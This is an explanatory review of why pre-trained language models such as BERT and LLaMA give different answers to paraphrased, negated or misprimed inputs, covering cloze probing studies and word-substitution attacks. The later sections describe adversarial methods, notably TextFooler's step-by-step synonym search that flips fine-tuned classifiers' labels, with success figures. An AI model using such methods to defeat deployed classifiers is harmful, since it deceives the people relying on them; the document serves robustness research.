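# Why pre-trained language models are vulnerable to small changes in their input, and what prompts reveal about it

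## What a pre-trained model learns, and what counts as a small change

A pre-trained language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing or next words, before it is adapted to a particular task. Developers build text classifiers, search engines, translation systems and chatbots on such models. A model that answers a question correctly may change its answer when a user makes a typo, picks a synonym or rephrases the question. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

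Changing one word can be enough to change a classifier's output. *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "You watch for that sense of openness, the little surprises", which a sentiment classifier correctly labelled positive. When Yang and colleagues replaced "the" with "of", the classifier labelled the sentence negative. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, had failed to change the label. Yang and colleagues got the replacement word by prompting a pre-trained model, and they concluded that prompts can expose basic flaws in such models, which fine-tuning can then repair. Testing that claim requires knowing what these models learn and how people use them.

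### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has 30,000 entries in BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the model used in many of the older experiments. A common word usually has its own entry, but a misspelling such as "discovred" usually doesn't, so the tokenizer breaks it into fragments and the model receives a different sequence than it would for "discovered".

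Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million adjustable weights and passes vectors of 768 numbers through 12 layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Inside each layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much to draw from each of the others and adds a mix of their vectors in those proportions. The hidden state for "surprises" therefore depends on whether "the" or "of" appears two words earlier.

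To predict a word, the model compares the final hidden state $h$ with a vector $w_v$ for every entry $v$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v \cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u \cdot h)}$$

This conversion, the softmax, makes the probabilities add up to one.

### Two training objectives

Models of BERT's kind learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. Most large language models of today learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, give both objectives in the same notation. For a text $x$ of $T$ tokens, next-word training minimises

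$$L_{\text{next}}(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

and masked training minimises

$$L_{\text{masked}}(x) = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_M)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_M$ is the text with those positions blanked out.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) illustrates the second formula with the sentence "The early bird catches the worm". If "early" and "worm" are hidden and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is 0.693 + 0.223, or about 0.92. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. To predict "early", a masked model can use "bird" and "catches", while a next-word model has only "The".

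Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for prediction. They replaced only 80% of those with the [MASK] symbol, swapped 10% for random tokens, and left 10% unchanged, because [MASK] never appears in the later tasks and they wanted to reduce this mismatch with pre-training. Xiao and Zhu add that the model predicts each masked word separately, although "early" and "worm" depend on each other.

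Researchers are still developing masked models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion weights and found that masked training was generally better for tasks such as classification, while next-word training learned faster at first. Next-word training followed by masked training beat masked training alone on the same computing budget. However, further training does not easily turn one kind of model into the other. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment by Weller and colleagues in which 50 billion tokens of training on the opposite objective failed to close the performance gap between matched models. Only a separate test can show whether a weakness found in BERT also exists in a next-word model.

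Neither formula has a term that compares two wordings of the same question. As Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, nothing in the training explicitly targets giving the same answer to both wordings. If a model does give the same answer, that is a by-product of predicting words well.

### Fine-tuning and prompting

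Fine-tuning, in its standard form, adds a new output layer. BERT puts a special marker at the start of every input, and the final hidden state $c$ at that marker serves as a summary of the whole text. The developer multiplies it by a new matrix $W$, with one row per label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}(Wc)_y$$

$W$ starts out random. Training on labelled examples then adjusts $W$ and, usually, all the pre-trained weights. For a two-label task on a model with hidden states of 1,024 numbers, $W$ alone has 2,048 new weights. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) consider this a lot to learn from a few dozen examples.

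Prompting needs no new layer. It rewrites the task as the word prediction that the model already does. To classify a review, one can give a masked model the text

> It is the best movie I have ever seen. It is a [MASK] movie.

and look at which word it prefers for the blank. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, break the procedure into three steps. The user puts the review into a template, the fixed wording with slots; the model scores the permitted answer words; and a rule maps the winning word to a label. If "good" gets probability 0.12 and "bad" gets 0.03, the label is positive. A prompt with a blank inside it like this one is a cloze prompt, and suits masked models. Next-word models take prompts that break off where the answer should begin, and those prompts can run to a full description of the task with worked examples.

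Fine-tuning and prompting can also be combined. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a masked model through a template, "It was [MASK]", with 16 labelled film reviews for each of two labels. With "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, accuracy averaged 92.7%, compared with 81.4% when they used a new output layer instead of the template. Swapping the two words lowered accuracy to 83.2%. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, so even 32 examples were enough to tie a label to an unrelated word. Chatbots also combine the two methods, since developers fine-tune them to follow instructions and users then prompt them.

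When a fine-tuned classifier fails, the cause may be the pre-trained weights, the new layer or the labelled examples. Prompting a model without fine-tuning it rules out the last two causes but adds another, the wording of the template.

### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is a small change to the characters, words or sentences of an input. The character and word examples below come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021), and the last row comes from Elazar and colleagues.

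| Level | Change | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Neighbouring key | Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? | Who is the Prime Monister of Canada? |
| Character | Letters swapped | What is the primary language in Iceland? | What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland? |
| Word | Synonyms | What precious stone is a form of pure carbon? | What valued rock is …? |
| Word | Verb form | What does a barometer measure? | What do a barometer measure? |
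| Word | Negation | What planet is known as the "red" planet? | What planet is not known …? |
| Sentence | Rephrasing | Homeland originally aired on [MASK] | Homeland premiered on [MASK] |

Moradi and Samwald applied their changes at random to imitate the noise of ordinary use, whereas an attacker searches for the change that does the most harm. A model can cope with nearly every typo and still fail on the one an attacker picks, so doing well on random changes doesn't show that it can withstand an attack.

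Research on such attacks began with images, where a change counts as small if no pixel changes by more than some amount $\epsilon$, so that a person sees the same picture. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, explain why this definition does not carry over to text. Words are discrete. There is no word halfway between "film" and "films", and an attacker who slightly changes a word's vector will usually get a vector that belongs to no word. Readers can also see any change to a text. And changing one word can change what a sentence means, while changing one pixel does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's line "Shall I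 compare thee to a summer's day?"

So with text, someone has to judge whether a change matters. When testing a model, a perturbation counts as meaning-preserving if it leaves the correct answer unchanged, which depends on the task. The negated question about the red planet still asks for a planet, so a system that sorts questions by type should give the same output as before, but a system that answers questions should give a different one. Conversely, in an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the sense of a passage but changes the correct answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

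### Definitions of the measures

An adversarial example is a perturbed input $x'$ that the model gets wrong, although a person would give it the same answer as the original input $x$. If $f$ is the model and $y$ the correct label, then $f(x) = y$ but $f(x') \neq y$. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) also requires $x'$ to be as close to $x$ as possible, but notes that there is no clear way to measure the distance between two sentences.

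Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a classifier that had labelled a review negative with 78% confidence. After they changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and made a few similar swaps, the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. Twenty volunteers then labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. Morris and colleagues later asked people whether the same attack preserved the *meaning* of the reviews, and the average rating was 2.70 out of 5, where 4 stood for "agree". The two findings are compatible because a review's meaning can change somewhat while its sentiment stays obviously negative. Under the definition above, the first test is the relevant one, though a model's error is more excusable when the meaning of the text has changed.

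Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a change that makes the model err. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy when its inputs are under attack. Take 100 reviews, of which a model gets 90 right, and an attack that flips 45 of those. The success rate is 45/90, or 50%, and the robust accuracy is 45/100, or 45%. In general,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

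Both figures are useful. If a second model gets only 60 of 100 reviews right and the attack makes it get 24 of those wrong, the attack's success rate is 40%. That makes the model look sturdier than the first, but its robust accuracy is only 36%. Both figures also depend on how much freedom the attack has. Yang and colleagues report that TextFooler had a 48% success rate against BERT on short film reviews when they allowed it five candidate replacements per word. With its original 50, they say, the rate exceeds 90%.

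Consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to different wordings of one question. Elazar and colleagues measure it as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer, where $n$ wordings make $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Suppose a model completes four wordings of the *Homeland* question with "Showtime" three times and "HBO" once. Only three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%. If the model answered "HBO" all four times, consistency would be 100% even though every answer was wrong. In Elazar and colleagues' tests, a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact was perfectly consistent and right 23.1% of the time.

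Prompt sensitivity is the broader notion of how much a model's output varies across prompts with the same meaning. The simplest of several measures is the spread in accuracy across those prompts. Gao and colleagues tested templates for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 77.2% with the blank between the two sentences and 65.8% with it at the end, a spread of 11.4 points.

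Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average next-word loss per token, $\exp(L_{\text{next}}/T)$. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10; if it gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Researchers use perplexity to check whether a perturbed sentence still reads naturally.

### The candidate explanations

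Seven explanations of the fragility are open to test, and more than one of them may be true.

- A model may answer from which words tend to occur together, so that new wording brings new associations and a new answer.
- The altered wording may be rare in the training text, or missing from it, which leaves the model with little to go on.
- A typo or an unusual word form may reach the model as a different series of tokens, with little resemblance to the original.
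- Sentences with the same meaning may have hidden states that lie far apart, a possibility that Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat mathematically.
- The internal components that produce the right answer may respond only weakly to some wordings, and other components may then outweigh them.
- Fine-tuning may damage what the model learned in pre-training, or teach it shortcuts that hold only for the labelled examples.
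- Part of the fragility may come from faulty measurement, which is why *Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for testing recent models, separates the variation due to the wording of prompts from the variation due to the difficulty of the tasks.

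## Fill-in-the-blank tests of models before fine-tuning

Since 2019, researchers have given cloze prompts to models that have not been fine-tuned, in the early years mostly BERT. If the answers change with the wording, fine-tuning cannot be the cause. The results are the main evidence for the view that pre-trained models answer by word association.

### Facts as cloze queries

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model could substitute for a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For their test, LAMA, they wrote one template by hand for each relation, filled in the subject and left a blank for the object, as in "Dante was born in [MASK]". The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank, and they counted the fact as known if the right word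 came first.

Most of the facts, 34,039 across 41 relations, came from Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia. The rest were birth and death details, common-sense statements such as "Ravens can fly", and 305 questions from a reading test. Petroni and colleagues reworded the questions, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]".

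BERT-large (340 million weights) ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the Wikidata facts. Always guessing the most common object for each relation would have scored 22.0%. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored 33.8%, but it had a large advantage because Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to state the facts. BERT-large did best on relations where each subject has one object and each object has one subject, such as capitals (74.5%), and worst on relations where both can have several, such as shared borders (24.3%).

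Petroni and colleagues treated these scores as a lower bound on what the model had stored, because another template might retrieve facts that theirs had missed. They also warned that BERT-large could answer correctly after learning only which objects appear near which subjects. Consistent with this, they found that BERT-large did better on objects that its training text mentioned often, while the number of mentions of the subject made no such difference.

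### Negation

If a model only associates "birds" with "fly", a "not" between them should make little difference. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested this by adding a negation to LAMA's queries. BERT-large completed both "Birds can [MASK]" and "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly", and gave the word a higher probability in the negated sentence (about 0.74, against 0.61).

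The researchers compared the model's answers to each pair of queries in two ways. The rank correlation measures how similarly the model ranks its whole vocabulary for the two queries, and is 100% if the rankings are identical. The overlap is the share of pairs in which the top word is the same. ELMo, in the table below, is an older model built on a different kind of network.

| Facts | BERT-large: rank correlation | BERT-large: same top word | ELMo 5.5B: rank correlation | ELMo 5.5B: same top word |
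|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 88.3% | 20.1% | 96.0% | 22.9% |
| Date of birth | 56.8% | 0.3% | 90.7% | 7.5% |
| Place of death | 87.0% | 13.2% | 95.9% | 80.7% |
| Wikidata, one-to-one | 47.2% | 22.7% | 93.0% | 56.5% |
| Wikidata, many-to-one | 84.8% | 45.0% | 96.3% | 89.4% |
| Wikidata, many-to-many | 88.9% | 54.2% | 96.2% | 80.5% |
| Common sense | 88.6% | 31.3% | 96.2% | 53.5% |
| Reading-test questions | 86.5% | 41.9% | 96.4% | 53.1% |

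A high rank correlation proves little by itself, because most words in the vocabulary are absurd in both sentences and will rank near the bottom of both lists. After a reviewer raised this, Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of queries with different subjects, such as "Einstein born in [MASK]" and "Newton born in [MASK]". In all but two groups of facts, the correlations were significantly lower than for the negated pairs, meaning that changing the name altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

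The overlap results for BERT-large are less bad than the bird example suggests. Its top word changed for more than half of the pairs in seven of the eight groups, and some of the new words were sensible. For "Lexus is not owned by [MASK]", the model predicted "Ferrari". For "The capital of X is not [MASK]", the top words were "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which continue the sentence naturally. With dates of birth, however, the top word nearly always changed, but the new predictions were often nonsense.

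### Misleading first words

In psychology, priming is the effect of one stimulus on the response to the next. Kassner and Schütze tested language models for it by putting a wrong answer and a question mark before a query, on the assumption that a person would ignore them. Given "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", BERT-large assigned "talk" a probability of about 0.82, and the probability of "fly" fell to 0.08.

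They used only queries that BERT-large had answered correctly, so precision started at 100% and any loss was due to the added text. They made four versions, which differ in how likely the added word is to mislead the model.

| Version | Added text | Example before "Munich is located in [MASK]" | Drop, place of birth | Drop, Wikidata many-to-one | Drop, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A random word | Dinosaurs? | 11.7 | 22.1 | 52.1 |
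| B | A correct answer to another query about the same relation | Somalia? | 44.7 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| C | A word that the model had ranked high, but with a probability at least 30% below the right one | Prussia? | 99.5 | 59.9 | 82.9 |
| D | As in C, followed by 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." | Prussia? … | 98.4 | 41.2 | 70.6 |

(The drops are in percentage points.)

"Dinosaurs?" does much less harm than "Prussia?", so the oddness of the opening alone doesn't explain the errors. The damage grows with how closely the added word is already tied to the query, as the association explanation predicts. In version D, the effect persists through 20 sentences of filler. One-to-one facts held up better, with a drop of 30.1 points in version C, and a few individual associations were too strong to dislodge. For example, "Secular? Quran is a [MASK] text" still gave "religious".

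In ordinary prose, a word that has just appeared is likely to appear again, so raising its probability generally helps a model predict text, even though it produces the wrong answer here. The error can also occur without a stray word and a question mark. For example, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

### An artificial language with as many negations as assertions

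Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles "not" badly because negated sentences are rare in its training text. To remove that imbalance, they trained the smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". The corpus had 200 subjects in ten groups and 20 adjectives in ten pairs of opposites. Members of a group shared the same properties, so if a group was good, "x is good" and "x is not bad" were true of every member.

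The corpus contained both the positive and the negative sentences for 70% of the subjects. For the other 30%, it contained only one kind, and Kassner and Schütze held out the other for the test. A model that had learned how "not" and opposites work could have filled the blank in "x is not [MASK]" using the sentence "x is good", or using the sentences about the rest of x's group.

The model was right on 90% of the sentences it had seen and 20% of those it had not, for both positive and negative sentences. Rarity therefore did not fully explain the errors, at least in this small setting. The model had memorised sentences of both kinds without learning the rule that connects them.

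They then fine-tuned the model to label whole sentences true or false, and accuracy on unseen sentences rose to 1.0. But the two figures come from different tasks. A true/false classifier chooses between two labels and gets half of a balanced test right by guessing, while a model that fills a blank has to produce the adjective. The fine-tuning data also included labeled false sentences, which the pre-training corpus had not. So the network can represent the distinction once it is trained on labels, but the score of 1.0 doesn't show that fine-tuning repairs the flaw, because the model might still fill in the blanks incorrectly.

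### One fact in many wordings

The plainest test of fragility only rephrases the question, whereas negation changes the right answer and a misleading first word adds something to the query. Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel for this purpose, with 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They took some templates from LAMA and an earlier automatically compiled collection, found others by searching Wikipedia, and wrote the rest. Language-technology students accepted 95.5% of a sample as paraphrases. The model chose from a list of possible answers for each relation, such as cities, which made the test easier than LAMA. Elazar and colleagues scored consistency on the 31 relations in which a subject has only one correct object.

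Take the relation between a product and its maker, and the car Nissan Livina Geniss. BERT-large gave these answers to three of the wordings:

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nissan Livina Geniss is produced by [MASK]. | Nissan |
| Nissan Livina Geniss is created by [MASK]. | Renault |
| Nissan Livina Geniss, created by [MASK]. | Renault |

Three wordings make $3 \times 2 / 2 = 3$ pairs. The answer for "produced by" differs from the other two, which match each other, so one pair in three matches and consistency for this car is 33%. If a second car got the same answer from all three wordings, the relation would have four matching pairs out of six, or 67%. With nine wordings there are 36 pairs, and if eight wordings agree, 28 of the 36 match, so the one different answer lowers consistency by 22 points.

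LAMA's wording is "is produced by", so this fact would have counted as known on LAMA. Elazar and colleagues also report a stricter score, which credits the model only if it gives the right answer with every wording, and the car example fails on that score. Over all relations, BERT-large was right on 48.1% of facts with LAMA's wording and on 29.5% with every wording. It was right with at least one wording on 65.7% of facts, though some of those answers will be lucky guesses, because the model had many attempts and a short list of options. Its consistency was 61.1%. RoBERTa-large, a similar model trained on more text, was lower on consistency (56.3%) and on the strict score (22.5%). Consistency also differed widely between relations, with BERT-large reaching 92% on capitals and only 44% on who owns what.

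The test is sensitive to changes smaller than a rephrasing. While preparing a translation of ParaRel into 45 languages for *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) tested the effect of removing a query's final full stop. English BERT's accuracy fell from 39% to 32% and its consistency from 57% to 53%. A multilingual version of BERT became three points less consistent in Japanese and five points more consistent in Chinese. Across all 46 languages, the two multilingual models they tested averaged 43% consistency. Translation errors may explain part of the inconsistency, since native speakers who reviewed 11 of the languages judged 16% of the templates they saw to be wrong.

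### Hidden states sort by wording

Elazar and colleagues also looked at how BERT represents the queries. They took the hidden state at the blank in the last layer, where the model makes its prediction, and clustered these vectors. The clusters mostly followed the template, so "The capital of Wales is [MASK]" was nearer to the same sentence about another country than to "Wales's capital, [MASK]". If the vectors mainly encoded the fact, queries about Wales would have clustered together whatever their wording.

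The data do not support the idea that the model is inconsistent because paraphrases lie far apart. The effect is clearest in the plot for capitals, which is one of the relations on which BERT-large is most consistent. When Elazar and colleagues compared relations, the strength of the clustering had almost no correlation with consistency in any model but one. Two distant hidden states can still give the same word the highest score. Whether the answer changes depends on how the difference between the states affects the candidate words' scores, which overall distance does not measure.

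### How much the template decides

The template weighs heavily in the hidden states. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested what the subject adds by removing it. They gave BERT-large the query "[MASK] was born in [MASK]" and recorded the probabilities for the second blank, then compared these with the model's predictions when the query included names. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations. For those relations, the template largely determined which answers the model favoured, regardless of the subject.

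LAMA can hide this tendency because its answers are unevenly distributed. For an average relation, the five most common answers cover 48% of the facts, so a model that favours common answers will often be right. Cao and colleagues built a second dataset with the same 41 relations in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The five most common answers covered under 8% of the facts in this dataset, but BERT-large's five most frequent predictions still covered 52%. BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

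Some of that fall may be because a balanced dataset contains more obscure places, and obscure facts are harder to get right. Still, 16.5% is far better than the template could achieve alone, since a model that gave one fixed answer per relation would be right on at most 1.7% of the balanced facts. The name does influence the answer, but the template sets the starting point. Cao and colleagues call this guided guessing.

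Their results also weaken the argument that LAMA gives a lower bound. Other researchers had searched for templates that score higher. For the place where a person works, "x was born in y" scored 40.3% and "x used to work in y" only 11.0%. For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.6% and "x is y citizen" scored zero. The winning templates score higher because they happen to favour answers that are common in the dataset, not because they express the question better. Giving BERT-large ten solved examples before each query raised precision from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly by showing the model what type of answer to give, such as a city, rather than by drawing out the fact. Among answers of the right type, the correct one rose in the ranking about as often as it fell.

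### Association or knowledge?

Kassner and Schütze concluded that BERT may not have learned facts, and that it mainly matches the current text against similar sentences from its training. Their argument is roughly that someone who knows that birds fly will say so however the question is worded, ignore a stray word, and answer differently when asked what birds cannot do. BERT often fails in all three respects, so they infer that it has learned associations between words instead. This conclusion is open to at least three objections.

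In a cloze query, BERT has to fill the blank even if its training text never mentioned the person in question, and a guess may well change with the wording. In ParaRel's tests, BERT-large gave the same answer to 48.1% of pairs of wordings for facts it got wrong in every wording, where it was presumably guessing, and to 65.2% for facts it got right at least once. Guessing therefore accounts for some of the inconsistency, but about a third of the pairs disagree even where the model seems to have learned the fact.

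Kassner and Schütze looked for a probability threshold that would separate valid answers to positive queries from invalid answers to negated ones. They found none, so the probabilities could not substitute for "I don't know". *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It keeps the cloze format on the grounds that this removes distractions such as style. *CaliDist* (2026) uses mispriming to assess confidence. It adds a distraction such as "Do you think the answer could be …?" and treats a change of answer as a sign that the model's confidence should be lower.

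ParaRel's paraphrases are also only approximate. A person can be "native to" a country without being born there, and the company that created a car may not be the one that produces it. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) reports further faults in the data. The same games console appeared twice, once with Sony as its maker and once with Nintendo. The list of birthplaces included both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model could give two true answers and be counted as inconsistent. Some combinations were clumsy English, such as "died at Edinburgh". These flaws affected the scores of every model tested.

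Still, these flaws cannot explain most of the inconsistency. After Hagström and colleagues removed the duplicates and one unsuitable relation, BERT-large's consistency was 60%, about the same as before. Elazar and colleagues also identified pairs of templates that share their vocabulary and grammatical structure and differ only in details such as tense or word order. These are close paraphrases, yet BERT-large gave different answers to the two templates in 21% of the pairs.

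The last objection is that fill-in-the-blank tests record only the final word, so they cannot show why a model answers a paraphrase incorrectly. A wrong answer is compatible with the model never having stored the fact, and also with the model having stored it but something else outweighing it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) concentrates on questions that a model answers correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. It interprets these as signs that the model may have the fact but does not hold on to it when the wording changes, and notes that nobody can easily determine whether a model truly knows something.

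### Larger models on ParaRel

BERT is small by later standards. Hagström and colleagues used the cleaned ParaRel to test LLaMA, a family of next-word models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and Atlas, which looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Right on every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 67% | 67% | 36% |
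| LLaMA, 65 billion weights | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas, 330 million weights, without retrieval | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Atlas, 330 million weights, with retrieval | 80% | 74% | 42% |

So the weakness extends beyond masked models. Increasing LLaMA's weights ninefold raised its consistency by only four points. Retrieval helped more. The comparison between the two Atlas rows slightly overstates the benefit of retrieval, because Atlas had not learned to work without it, but a small model with access to Wikipedia was slightly more consistent than one with nearly 200 times as many weights. Even so, the small model gave conflicting answers to a quarter of the pairs.

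Consistency does not rise steadily with more training text either. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text and found consistency of 37% after one million words, 30% after ten million, 32% after 100 million and 51% after a billion. The one-million-word model was also smaller than the others, which makes the comparison less clear, and it got only 11% of the facts right.

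Later tests use ordinary questions instead of blanks. *RoParQ* (2025) tests models as large as the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and measures how much their accuracy varies across three versions of each question. This standard is looser than ParaRel's because a model that picks different wrong options for different versions of a question still counts as perfectly consistent.

### Distracting words in newer models

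Newer models also show the effect of "Talk?", now called contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that they raise the probability of any token that has appeared in the prompt, even one drawn at random from a collection of texts. The strength of the effect also depends on the meaning of the added text, as it did in versions A to C. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same effect for whole sentences. Across 26 models, a sentence in the prompt became more probable as output even if it was false. The effect was weaker in larger models. Switching off the 2% to 4% of attention heads that controlled it reduced the effect without harming performance.

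Entrainment is a milder finding than mispriming, because a rise in probability need not change the answer. But distractions can also change a model's decisions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding irrelevant details to moral questions changed models' judgements. Larger models were only slightly steadier, with exceptions. Telling models to ignore the irrelevant details did not reliably help, and in some model families it made the effect larger.

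### Negation in newer models

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models and two commercial ones on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The dataset has about 105,000 pairs, some of them about pictures. The paper measured how often a model that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) did so in 37% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 52% and Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) in 71%. An AI model judged whether two answers were the same, and in a sample it agreed with the majority of three people 98% of the time.

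The repetition rate was higher on unfinished sentences, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", than on questions. It was 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 56% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A model trained to be helpful might take the "not" in a strange question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a slip, but that does not explain the repetition on unfinished sentences, which contain no user's question to reinterpret.

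Within the Gemma family, repetition fell from 61% in the smallest model to 37% in the largest. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study of older models by Truong and colleagues, which found that larger models were no more sensitive to negation than small ones, and sometimes less, unless they had been instruction fine-tuned. All the Gemma models in Yoon and colleagues' test had been instruction fine-tuned, so their scores do not show what models learn from pre-training alone.

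In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mainly used versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral without fine-tuning. They gave six open models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", and checked whether each model preferred a word that fits the negated sentence or one that fits the sentence without the negation. The models were right on 92% to 97% of the positive sentences but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. In 95% to 98% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right word, but often not far enough for the model to prefer it.

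This result shows something cloze tests cannot: at least for these sentences, the models do process the "not", but something outweighs it. Zhou and colleagues found part of the cause by stopping the attention heads in the later layers from drawing on other words in the sentence. This raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%, and the other five models improved too. The researchers describe these heads as taking a shortcut by promoting words that go with "fly", such as "bird", whatever the rest of the sentence says, and they trace this behavior to pre-training.

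This is word association in Kassner and Schütze's sense, and here there is causal evidence for it. But it competes with a process that does respond to the negation, so "association, not knowledge" is too simple. Association also doesn't explain all the errors. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the late heads, about a third of the negated sentences still came out wrong, even when they made the cut at the layer that gave the best result. Yoon and colleagues found another cause in the models they examined, where negation works partly by weakening the retrieval of the original answer. This weakening is often too slight when the model is confident, so the models repeated their original answers most often on the questions where they had been surest of them.

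## Word-substitution attacks on fine-tuned classifiers

Cloze tests examine a model before fine-tuning, but its sensitivity to wording remains afterwards. When BERT was the usual starting point, developers built classifiers by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled texts. An attacker can make such a classifier fail on most of the texts it previously got right by replacing a few words in each.

It is less clear that pre-training is to blame. Yang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned classifier inherits flaws from its pre-trained model, and that prompts can reveal them. Their main evidence is an attack that uses a prompt to choose the replacement words. Judging this evidence requires knowing how well word substitution works without prompts.

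### Searching for synonyms

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses trial and error to find synonyms that cause a classifier to mislabel a text. It needs only the label and confidence that the classifier returns for each text submitted, without access to the classifier's weights or training data.

TextFooler first works out which words matter most, by deleting each word in turn. If $F_y(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without its $i$-th word, then the importance of that word is

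$$I_i = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the new label to that word's importance score. It skips function words such as "the" and "when" because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

TextFooler then starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements, using a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate sentence-similarity program. It submits the sentence to the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowered the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

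One review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked fine-tuned BERT on several tasks. In SNLI, the last row below, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack changes only the second sentence.

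| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News by topic (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
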